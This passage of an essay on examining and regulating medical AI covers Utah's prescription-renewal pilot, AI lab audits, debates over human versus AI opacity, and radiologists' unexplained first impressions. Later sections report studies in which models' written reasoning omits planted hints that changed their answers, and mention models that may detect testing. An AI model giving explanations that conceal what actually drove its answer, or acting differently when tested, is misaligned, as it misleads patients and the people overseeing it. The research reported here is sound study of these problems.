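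Doctors have an interest in keeping out competitors, and Cicero's health policy director, Adam Meier, thinks the opposition comes mainly from economic fears. But a blood thinner is dangerous for someone with an ulcer, whatever Smith's motives are. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

In November 2026, more than a year after the parties signed the agreement, the pilot was still in phase one, in which a licensed practitioner authorised every request. By then the state's programme had added three more companies, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Nobody yet knows how Doctronic's system performs when no doctor checks a renewal first.

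### Examining something that is not a person

An examination tests a tiny part of what a doctor will later do. Examiners can rely on it because human abilities tend to go together. A candidate who takes a good history from an actor can probably also tell when a real patient is confused. The connection is imperfect even in doctors. Tamblyn and colleagues found that communication scores predicted complaints even after accounting for scores on clinical decisions in a written examination, so neither test could replace the other.

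Related skills may be much less closely connected in AI systems than in people. Rao and colleagues found language models better at naming a final diagnosis than at listing the possibilities, and it is hard to imagine a doctor who could do only the first. Doctronic's proposal to Utah for AI prescription renewals relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. If a doctor diagnosed that well, few people would ask for separate proof that she could renew a prescription. Bressman thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. That seems right, because success at diagnosis is weaker evidence about renewals for a machine than for a person.

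Regulators can avoid most of this problem by testing a system on the exact task they are approving it for, for instance on thousands of past renewal requests. This works best for narrow systems, however. Under Cicero's model law, a single company could diagnose, treat, triage and prescribe, and nobody could list in advance everything its system would have to do.

A licence also belongs to one person, who usually changes slowly, whereas a company can replace a model overnight. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, after physicians found some refusals too cautious. If the published percentages cover all the refusals, the overly cautious ones are about 9 of every 100 requests. But a more permissive system might also approve some of the 19 in every 100 that physicians agreed it should not renew, and we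 can't tell how many from the earlier results.

The natural remedy is for regulators to approve one version at a time and make the company repeat the tests before it releases another. This would slow down improvements, including repairs to known faults, so regulators would need to let urgent repairs through and test them afterwards. Copying a model can spread a flaw to every patient who uses it, but it also means that one examination covers every copy and the company can repair them all at once, neither of which is possible with doctors.

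Human examiners can also usually do the work they examine. Surgeons judge other surgeons, for example, and can tell a skilful result from a lucky one. Examiners lose this advantage when an AI surpasses them. Utah measures Doctronic's system partly by how often physicians agree with it, so the system would score worse if it noticed a dangerous drug interaction that they had all missed. In Microsoft's simulated emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%. If their errors were unrelated, MAI-DxO alone would be right about four and a half times as often as the physicians alone (0.80 × 0.53 against 0.20 × 0.47). Physicians who graded the system by their own opinions would therefore mark many right answers wrong.

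Examiners can avoid this by relying on results instead of opinions, as the assessors of AlphaFold2 did. Utah could similarly count how many patients bled or went to hospital after a renewal. This takes time, and it does not help with questions that no later result can settle.

Supervised probation is another partial answer, since doctors can watch a system work before they let it act alone. Gray and colleagues found that supervisors' general impressions of human trainees failed to predict patient deaths, so their general impressions of AI may also be of limited use. Probation should be more informative if it counts specific errors, as Utah's does.

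Theunissen and Browning think the checking must continue for as long as a model is in use. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a model from Epic that predicted which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning find this defensible because the alternatives then were hearsay and unreviewed studies. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, and they think hospitals could no longer justify relying on the model without an independent test.

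Continuous monitoring also depends on someone checking for the right errors. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen, were already standard when researchers showed in 2020 that they often read too high for people with darker skin. As a result, some patients in danger looked safe. Theunissen and Browning trace the problem to testing in a mostly white community. Regulators and hospitals could have found it much earlier by comparing the readings with blood samples separately for patients with lighter and darker skin.

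### Auditors for the AI companies

In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee at each company by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

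The auditors' job is to monitor "model safety", and the planned controls are meant partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company whose model reads scans badly could still pass such an audit, so a patient should not treat the audit as a medical credential.

The companies will also hire their own auditors, while medical students don't hire their examiners. The audits could still be useful. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, and investors still have reason to rely on the results, because accountants work to standards their clients didn't write and can lose their licences for ignoring them. The public would have more reason to believe a favourable report from an auditor of AI who faced similar penalties.

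## Whether human experts are as opaque as AI systems

An auditor of a medical AI system has to decide whether good results are enough or whether the company must also explain how the system reaches them. Hospitals employ radiologists without requiring such an explanation. A radiologist can point to the patch on a scan that worried her, but she can't say how her brain turned the image into a diagnosis. According to the double standard argument, it is a mistake to ask more of the AI system.

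### The double standard argument

The best-known version comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. A critic, Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets it out in three steps:

1. People who make decisions are no more transparent than opaque AI systems.
2. If that is so, it is wrong to ask opaque AI for more transparency.
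3. So it is wrong to ask opaque AI for more transparency.

In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords called for a ban on any AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee was willing to give up some accuracy for this in fields such as law and medicine. Zerilli and colleagues object that judges and doctors can't meet this standard either. They think people should have a right to an explanation of decisions about them, but that the explanation shouldn't have to describe the inner workings of the person or system that made the decision.

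Much of Zerilli and colleagues' evidence for step 1 is about judges. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence and say which mattered most, but can't say how she arrived at those weights. She may decide what outcome would be fair first, then look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overrule her view of whether a witness was honest, so that part of her reasoning gets little scrutiny. Judges are also about as vulnerable as jurors to prejudicial news coverage, according to a review that Zerilli and colleagues cite. London makes a similar point about doctors, whose clinical judgment often rests on experience they can't put into words.

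Zerilli and colleagues think a good explanation of a decision gives the kind of reasons people give each other. They take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for explaining what something does by treating it as having beliefs and aims. For example, "Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house" is a good explanation, though it leaves out what her neurons did. An insurer's AI system could likewise give a driver the explanation that he would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of his driving had been at night.

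On step 2, Zerilli and colleagues held that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides. The one exception they allowed was that regulators could probably hold AI to a higher standard if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They didn't think this justified demanding more transparency, because as far as they knew nobody had argued that AI could be more transparent than people.

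However, the evidence about judges is a poor guide to how opaque specialists are. A judge's feeling that a witness is lying is about as opaque as human judgment gets, and no colleague can check it by viewing the witness's face on a screen. The argument from precedent compares AI with specialists such as radiologists, so whether their reasoning is hidden matters more.

### People who misreport the causes of their judgments

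*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. The researchers also found a preference for the right when they showed 378 people four different nightgowns.

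Another experiment provides more evidence about where such explanations come from. Nisbett and a colleague gave women a file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Each participant judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, and then said how much each fact had affected each judgment. The researchers measured the actual effects by comparing the judgments of participants who had seen different files.

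For intelligence, the participants' reports closely matched the real effects, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the other judgments they hardly matched, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. The researchers also asked people who had never seen a file to guess how such facts would affect their judgments. Their guesses were about as accurate as the participants' reports for all four judgments. So the participants seem to have known no more about their own thinking than an outsider could guess. They were right about intelligence because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem clever.

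Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, a 1981 critique, concludes that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain their own data. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking experiment as evidence against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

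Even if we take the results at face value, they don't transfer easily to a specialist. The stockings were identical, so no shopper could have had a good reason for preferring one pair. Two mammograms may differ in ways that doctors have studied for decades. Nisbett and Wilson discuss research on clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who said how heavily they relied on various test scores or financial figures. Their answers differed seriously from the weights that best fitted their decisions, but in almost all the studies the two matched at least partly. Nisbett and Wilson thought they matched because these professionals had formally learned which factors should count. They expected the same of car mechanics who diagnose ignition trouble.

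They didn't count this as real self-knowledge, since the professionals might only have been remembering their textbooks. This matters less to a patient, because if a radiologist follows the rules she learned and can state them, other radiologists can check whether the rules are good and whether the scan fits them. The research supports step 1 best where experts have no agreed rules to follow, or where something they would never think to mention affects their judgment.

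### What radiologists see in half a second

Radiologists sometimes rely on hunches they can't explain. A researcher who studied this told WBUR (2016) that they say things like "Sometimes when the image comes up, I just know it's bad." In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested whether such hunches were accurate by showing experienced radiologists mammograms for half a second each. The radiologists rated each mammogram from 0 (certainly call this patient back) to 100 (certainly normal), then marked where they thought the problem was on an outline of the breast.

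The radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones much better than chance. BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016) gives their success rate as about 75% and their average experience as about 20 years. But they could not say where the abnormality was. In the most successful version of the first experiment, they marked the right place 21% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

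Evans and colleagues then tried to find out what the radiologists were responding to:

- It was not just a mismatch between the two breasts, because radiologists still beat chance when they saw only one.
- There was no evidence that it was how dense the breast looked.
- It was mostly in the fine detail. Radiologists did about as well when the researchers removed the coarse features of the image, and much worse when they removed the fine ones.
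- It was not only in the tumour. Radiologists did better than chance with small patches of tissue that contained no tumour, and even with patches from the other, healthy breast.

The radiologists were using a faint pattern spread through the tissue that neither they nor their colleagues could describe. This is the best evidence that specialists can be opaque in the way AI systems are. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that untrained people did worse at the same kind of task. Radiologists must therefore have learned the pattern, and they seem to have learned it from examples, as a neural network does.

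Radiologists don't diagnose cancer from a first glimpse, and Evans and colleagues write that "no one would suggest" doing so. One reason is that breast cancer is rare among screened women. Evans and colleagues put the share at about 0.3%, or 300 in every 100,000. If a half-second impression is right 75% of the time, both for women with cancer and for women without it, it would correctly flag 225 of the 300 but also flag 24,925 healthy women. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged women would have cancer. Radiologists who relied on these impressions would call back about 25% of everyone screened, compared with about 10% in ordinary North American screening.

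The impressions are also unstable. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, showed 39 readers the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart, for half a second each time. Only 13 readers agreed with their own earlier ratings at 0.6 or better, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.6 is a common minimum for research. Agreement between different readers was 0.31. The researchers had earlier found that readers who were good at the half-second task were not necessarily good at normal reading, which suggests that a good radiologist needs much more than accurate first impressions.

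A radiologist who has a bad feeling about an image keeps looking. If she finds a small mass with ragged edges, she can show it to a colleague as evidence, and the colleague can judge it without knowing anything about the feeling. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm should likewise help us understand why its decision is correct, which is different from revealing how it reached the decision. An AI system that marks a suspicious area can meet this demand at least partly, because a radiologist can look at the area and judge for herself.

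If a specialist is opaque only in her hunches, and nobody accepts her hunches as diagnoses, she is not a precedent for accepting an opaque diagnosis from a machine. But defenders of the precedent have a good reply. We reject hunches because they are often wrong, and we would probably treat them differently if they were not. Suppose a radiologist screens 100,000 women, 300 of whom have cancer, and her first impression is right for 99% of the women with cancer and 99% of those without it. She would pick out 297 women with cancer and 997 without it, so almost a quarter of the women she picked out would have cancer. It would be foolish not to call those women back, even if she could give no reason.

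Researchers can also study a hunch from the outside. One example is the study *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, whose title states its result. Radiomic features are properties of a medical image, such as texture, that software measures. Researchers learned something about the radiologists' hidden signal by varying the images and recording the responses, a method they also use to study opaque networks.

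### Why doctors seem easier to understand

If doctors are more opaque than they look, people may prefer them to machines partly by mistake. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, tested this in five experiments with 2,699 people, having registered their plans in advance. In the first, they asked some participants how well they understood the way a doctor examines skin scans for cancer, and asked others the same question about an algorithm. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). They then had to explain the process, step by step and in order, before rating their understanding again. In a poster on the research, Cadario (2020) reported these average ratings:

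| How well participants thought they understood | Before explaining | After explaining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor | 5.08 | 4.52 | −0.56 |
| An algorithm | 3.99 | 3.83 | −0.16 |

Trying to explain the doctor's thinking made people less sure they understood it, but trying to explain the algorithm had much less effect. The gap in how well people felt they understood the two shrank from 1.09 points to 0.69. People apparently assume they know how a doctor thinks, perhaps because they know what it is like to worry about a mole, and discover how little they know when they have to write it down.

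In later experiments the researchers showed some participants a simple picture of how a diagnosis works. One version of the algorithm's picture showed a photograph of a mole, a library of harmless and cancerous moles to compare it with, and a verdict of low or high risk. Seeing the picture made people more willing to use the algorithm without making them less willing to use a doctor. The preference for doctors fell from 0.57 points on a seven-point scale to 0.01 in one experiment, and from 1.08 to 0.58 in another. The researchers also ran two Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. About 6.4% of people clicked on the one with a brief explanation of how the algorithm worked, compared with 3.3% for the one without.

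These results are about attitudes, and they count against anyone who says they believe their doctor because they understand how the doctor thinks. Hardly anyone in this debate says that. The argument from precedent starts from the fact that patients don't understand their doctors, and it justifies relying on them by pointing to records, colleagues, institutions or the doctor's duty to answer for mistakes. So a patient can be badly wrong about how well she understands her doctor and still have excellent reasons to believe him.

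The effect of the pictures should worry people on both sides, because nobody can tell from a picture of a mole next to a library of moles how often the app is right. A useless app could show the same picture. If a feeling of understanding makes people more willing to use a system regardless of its quality, companies can easily win patients' confidence without earning it.

Outside medicine, people also overrate how well they understand human decision-makers, according to a report in The Psychologist. The researchers it covers concluded that it may be harmful to demand more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people we only think we understand. The report's writer noted that this depends on the algorithms being more accurate, and that evidence of a good record would ease concerns about a person or an algorithm.

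### Familiar and unfamiliar failures

Hill is willing to grant that AI may be as transparent as people, but disputes step 2. On this view, the important question is what the hidden part might do. Human brains evolved slowly, in similar environments, and what is hidden is much the same in everyone. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. Nobody knows exactly how a manager decides whom to hire, but we are familiar with managers who favour people like themselves. An AI system might discriminate in a way that nobody looks for because nobody has seen it before.

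Hill also mentions the fear among some writers on AI risk that an AI system could carry out its instructions in a strange way that destroyed humanity, such as by turning the universe into paper clips. No human decision-maker would choose that, however opaque their decision process. If an AI system could also give plausible reasons for whatever it did, as people can, its explanations would make the danger harder to see.

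The radiologists' first impressions agreed poorly with one another, so the claim that human opacity is uniform should be treated with some caution. Hill could answer that although their verdicts varied, they err in familiar ways. A tired radiologist may overlook a faint mass, but won't mistake a mammogram for a toaster because of a sticker in the corner, as Brown's image classifiers might.

Hill's argument seems to support longer and wider testing, with new tests after each change, more than it supports a need for explanations. Hill says there might be no relevant difference between people and opaque AI if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as we do, and we had observed it for long enough to find it as predictable as people. Observation could make a system predictable without anyone understanding it.

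Testing can easily miss rare mistakes, however. Suppose a system makes a bizarre and dangerous mistake on one scan in 10,000. A test on 1,000 scans has only about a 10% chance of including one, and it would take about 30,000 scans to raise the chance to 95%. With human experts, our knowledge of people can make up for small tests. We know less about a new kind of machine, so any understanding of what it responds to is useful for choosing which unusual cases to test.

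Understanding matters even more with general-purpose models that may detect when they are being tested, because they might detect further tests too. Evidence about such a model's internal workings could then reveal what more testing can't. This is the strongest argument for Hill's conclusion, though it hardly applies to a program that only sorts mammograms.

### Explaining the design

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. In the first, only an explanation of the system's design is adequate. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor sent a wrong reading of the plane's angle, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. The sort of explanation Zerilli and colleagues prefer would say that the system "believed" the nose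 was too high and "decided" to lower it. This is correct but doesn't help prevent another crash. The useful explanation is that the designers had made the system depend heavily on one sensor.

We can't usually explain a person's decision by describing the design of their brain, and we couldn't redesign the brain if we did, but engineers can often do both with a machine. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for what machines do than for what people do, and should normally insist on knowing more about how machines work. Engineers can also often describe a program's design in far more detail than neuroscientists can describe a brain, which answers the claim that nobody had shown AI could be more transparent than people.

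This is convincing about aircraft, but the system in the 737 Max was not opaque to its makers in the way a large neural network is. Investigators could trace the fault to a design choice, which developers often can't do when a network misreads a scan. So the example supports requiring companies to disclose what they can explain, such as which scanners a system needs and what happens if an image arrives damaged. It doesn't show that hospitals should reject a system because part of it remains unexplained.

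Feeding the system a false sensor reading in a simulator might also have exposed the fault in the plane. But knowing that the system relied so heavily on one sensor would make that test an obvious one to run. Similarly, anyone who looked at Caruana's readable model of pneumonia patients could find its odd rule about asthma.

In the second situation, the AI is a "proper" black box, whose reasons we can't put into human terms at all. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that recognises dogs from the colours of 1,200 pixels. One feature it uses might be the seventh power of one pixel's value, divided by the cube of another's, multiplied by a third and by the cube root of a fourth. This may be an excellent sign of a dog, but no belief about dogs corresponds to it. If a second program reports that the network saw four legs, nobody can check whether that explanation is faithful, meaning that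 it gives what actually produced the decision.

This weakens step 1 more than step 2. Zerilli and colleagues thought AI could give us the same sort of reasons as people do, whereas such a network may give us only a plausible substitute. But the radiologists' half-second impressions are also a black box, or close to one. The radiologists respond to a pattern of fine texture across the whole breast, and the nearest they can get to a reason is "it looks bad". We let them use these impressions to decide where to look harder without first explaining the pattern. We judge the impressions by how often they are right, which is not often enough for radiologists to rely on them alone.

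Applied to AI, the same rule requires a hospital to find out how often the network is right and to treat any accompanying explanation as unproven. A fully opaque system that offered no reasons could satisfy this rule. So although Günther and Kasirzadeh show that some explanations of AI deserve little weight, they would need a further argument to show that a patient must have one.

### Living up to a stated reason

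Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, defends human explanations in a different way. Even if a stated reason did not cause a decision, it can affect the next one. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has told people what to expect of her. If she then hires someone with no experience, they will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she has to start deciding the way she said she did, so an explanation that began as a guess about herself can become true.

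Peters has some evidence for this from experiments in which people gave reasons for choices they had not made. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs before asking them why. Most didn't notice, and defended the face they had rejected. When they later chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a similar experiment about political statements, people who had been tricked into thinking they held a different opinion still held that opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

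Unlike a person, an AI system explained by a separate program is not influenced by the explanation. Peters imagines a system that predicts which prisoners will reoffend, trained on records in which age and ethnicity are correlated. The system uses ethnicity, but the explaining program reports that it used age. This explanation looks accurate because it will often lead people to the right prediction, and the system will go on using ethnicity until a programmer notices. A judge who gave the same false explanation could at least try to base later decisions on age.

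Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent for this reason, and allows that people often fail to do what they say. Even so, the argument seems too optimistic in inferring that stated reasons must be fairly reliable because people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency. People can be inconsistent without anyone noticing. The readers in the mammogram experiment often disagreed with their own earlier impressions, and outside an experiment nobody would have shown them the same image twice. Those readers gave no reasons for their impressions, but radiologists who do give reasons also seldom see the same scan again, so their inconsistency could go unnoticed too.

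Acting on the reason one has given is not always an improvement either. The people in the photograph experiment became more consistent by adopting a preference that came from a trick. A radiologist who says she looks for ragged edges, and then looks for nothing else, becomes easier to predict but may miss cancers that her vaguer impression would have caught.

Peters also argues that an expert's hunches often began as explicit reasoning. Doctors learn rules that their profession has examined and practise them until they no longer have to think about them, whereas a network learns patterns that nobody has approved. The argument is plausible for much of medicine, though Peters admits that people can absorb prejudices in the same way. It fits the half-second impressions less well. Radiologists could use that pattern before anyone had worked out where in the image it was, so their teachers can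 hardly have taught it as a rule.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so this reasoning can affect the decision, unlike the output of Peters's explaining program. But it usually doesn't constrain the model's answers in later conversations. If one patient learns from a chatbot that a drug is unsafe with alcohol, that answer isn't normally part of the input when the next patient asks.

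Developers can check for this kind of inconsistency by giving a system the same case a thousand times in slightly different words, or by changing only a prisoner's ethnicity and seeing whether the prediction changes. Nobody can test a judge this way. In the prisoner example, the test would show that the explanation was false, and the developers could then fix the system without relying on it to correct itself. So Peters gives people a good reason to distrust AI systems' explanations and to test whether the systems behave as those explanations imply, but does not show that people must understand a system before they rely on it.

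For human experts, the effect also depends on other people. Peters expects it to be strongest in fields like medicine and law, where colleagues hear an expert's reasons and can object when she departs from them. A radiologist who reads scans alone at night, and whose reports nobody compares, is under much less pressure to follow the reasons she gives.

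## What questioning an expert achieves

A patient can ask a radiologist about his own scan, even though he can't check whether she applies the reasons she gives consistently across scans. Critics of the argument from precedent often object that opaque AI systems don't offer this chance. The patient usually can't judge the medical part of the answer, so how much this difference matters depends on what he gets out of asking.

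### What a patient can learn by asking why

Suppose the radiologist says the pale patch is probably cancer and recommends a biopsy. The patient could gain several things by asking why, and only some of them require her explanation to describe accurately how she reached her decision.

| What the patient gains | Example | Does the explanation have to be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| A check that she considered a fact | He once had surgery at that spot and asks if she allowed for the scar | Yes, if he takes her word for it |
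| The correction of a wrong fact | She mentions that he smokes, and he never has | No, but he can correct only what she mentions |
| The exposure of a value choice | She would accept ten needless biopsies to avoid missing one cancer | Only if he wants to know her motives |
| Evidence of competence | She explains why the patch doesn't look like an old infection | No |

If the expert says she allowed for the scar when she didn't know about it, the patient is worse off than if he hadn't asked. But he can tell her about the surgery and ask her to look again, and then it no longer matters what she was thinking the first time.

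If a patient corrects his doctor about his smoking, the correction is useful even if smoking had nothing to do with the diagnosis, because she can then say whether it changes anything. He can't correct her if she opened last year's scan by mistake and doesn't mention the date.

The patient needs no medical training to disagree with his doctor about the ten needless biopsies. He may be frail, and more afraid of the procedure than she assumed. He can dispute the reasons she gives even if she actually recommended the biopsy out of habit. Her motives matter more if the clinic earns money from biopsies, which she is unlikely to mention.

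### Judging the argument and judging the arguer

Evidence of competence is harder to assess. Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can justify a listener's belief. In *direct* argumentative justification, the listener has good reason to believe the conclusion because he has good reason to believe the premises and to think they support it. Another radiologist can get this kind of justification by looking at the patch. In *indirect* argumentative justification, the listener infers from how the expert argues that she knows her subject, and then that she is probably right.

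Goldman imagines two experts debating in front of someone who can't follow the details. The first expert has a rebuttal whenever the second offers evidence, but the second never has a rebuttal to the first's evidence. The listener can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good. Even so, Goldman thinks the listener can reasonably take this pattern as an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more, because superior knowledge would explain it well.

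Neither kind of justification requires a faithful explanation. A ragged mass is a good reason to suspect cancer even if the radiologist found it by following a hunch. And she needs to know a lot about scans to answer objections well, whatever first made her suspicious.

Goldman warns that style is a much weaker sign of expertise than substance. Quick, smooth answers may show that an expert has thought about the objections before, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's point that an expert's manner is especially untrustworthy where people will pay a lot for a convincing manner. This is a serious problem for chatbots, because companies train them partly to produce answers that people like.

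### People who defend choices they did not make

Peters used the experiments with swapped photographs to argue that people grow into the reasons they give. The experiments also show how little a listener can learn from a confident explanation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked 120 people to pick the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, they used a card trick to swap the chosen photograph for the rejected one. They asked participants to explain every switched choice and some of the others.

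Participants noticed 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they reported only afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

Some people gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their real choice, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn face. Raters who didn't know which choices had been switched found the explanations for those choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. So a listener could not have used these qualities to pick out the invented reasons.

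Attractiveness is a matter of taste, and the participants had little at stake. But people also miss switches when there is a right answer. In *Witnesses' blindness for their own facial recognition decisions* (2013), a field study, researchers replaced the person a witness had picked from a line-up with someone else. About 41% of witnesses failed to notice.

A radiologist's reasons are easier to check than a witness's, because other people can look at the scan but not at the witness's memory. If someone swapped her scan and she described a ragged mass that wasn't there, a colleague could point this out. These experiments therefore give us good reason to doubt an expert's account of her own thinking, but much less reason to doubt her argument about something her colleagues can examine.

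### AI systems that answer questions

Unlike a program that only sorts scans, a language model can answer questions. In *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, published on the BMJ's medical ethics blog in April 2025, Zohny argued that such a system can in some ways be more transparent than a doctor. Zohny's example is AMIE, a Google system that talks to patients and plans their care over several visits. One part holds the conversation, while another works out what to do, writes out its reasoning step by step and cites clinical guidelines. Doctors can explain themselves too, but few set out their reasoning so consistently.

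Zohny also describes a study in which reviewers compared AMIE's care plans with those of primary care physicians without knowing who had written which. Over three visits, 89–93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations fitted the guidelines, compared with 75–81% of the physicians'. Reviewers said they would want AMIE's plan for themselves or their family in 42% of cases and the physician's in 8%. The patients were simulated, however, and these figures measure the plans' quality, not their transparency, since a doctor could write an excellent plan without being able to say how she thought of it.

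Zohny concedes that AMIE's inner workings remain opaque and that some of its written reasoning may be after-the-fact justification. Zohny suggests that the citations may deserve more weight. That seems right, because a doctor who looks up a cited guideline and finds that it supports the treatment has what Goldman calls direct justification, whatever led AMIE to recommend it. The patient benefits less, since he probably can't tell whether the guideline fits his case.

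### Testing stated reasons with planted hints

Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons and compare them with the stated ones, so they introduce a known influence on its answer and check whether the model mentions it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

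Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in about 29% of runs. On average, their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of the switches that Young scored, with a range of 40% to 90% across models.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's version and 75% in Young's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used another version and found 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and only 7% for a DeepSeek model without training in step-by-step reasoning. The rates also depend on how the reasoning is scored. One of Young's hints was that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer was correct. A method that mostly looked for any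 mention of the professor counted 97% of the reasoning as faithful, while a stricter one that checked whether the reasoning relied on the professor counted 54%.

Users may also see less than researchers do. By counting keywords, Young found that the models' working mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, but their final answers mentioned it only about 28.6% of the time. A patient who reads only the answer would usually not learn what had influenced it.

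Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested how hints affected the answers of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 100 questions in the style of a medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got 86–92% right. When given a hint that a wrong answer was correct, they chose that answer 74–85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

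Following the hint is understandable, because it stated outright which option was correct. It is more worrying that the explanations didn't mention it. Suppose a family doctor writes in a referral letter that a mole is harmless, and a model agrees because of the letter but gives the mole's even colour as its reason. The dermatologist would think the model had judged the mole independently of the letter.

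None of these researchers tried the same hints on doctors. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment also failed to mention what had influenced them, so doctors might not mention the hints either. The tests are a good reason not to take a model's explanations at face value, but they don't show that a doctor's explanations are any more faithful.

### Removing the reasons one at a time

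Another way to test an explanation is to remove a reason it gives and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues had each model write out its reasoning, then blanked out the part of the question that matched each step, one step at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six other models on 150 questions, in which removing a medical concept the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time.

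In one case studied by Bolla and colleagues, a newborn had an unusually small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. A model's explanation for its answer listed both the facial features and the heart defect. The answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect, but not when they removed the facial features. They treat the facial features as a stated reason that the model did not use.

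This inference can fail because a good diagnosis often has more support than it needs. Suppose a patient starts with a 10% chance of cancer and has five independent signs, each of which triples the odds. Together they raise the chance to about 96%. If any one sign were missing, the chance would still be 90%, so a sensible doctor would give the same diagnosis. By this test, none of the signs contributed to the diagnosis, even though all five contributed equally.

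The same problem affects another of Bolla and colleagues' results. Removing a concept the model had cited changed 21% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and make up plausible reasons afterwards. But questions with many clues are easier to get right, and removing one of those clues matters less, so the same pattern could appear even if every explanation were faithful.

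The hint tests are better evidence because the answer changed when the researchers added the hint. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the removal test by Afolabi and colleagues the closest thing yet to a test of faithful reasoning in medicine, but notes that it was small and used only multiple-choice questions. That format differs from medical practice, where doctors don't usually choose from a list that includes the right answer.

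### Hard problems without visible working

People have had one fairly good reason to believe a model's written reasoning, which is that the model needed it to get the answer. Someone who multiplies 12 by 15 in their head can write down any method afterwards. But if they multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, the working they show is probably the working they did.

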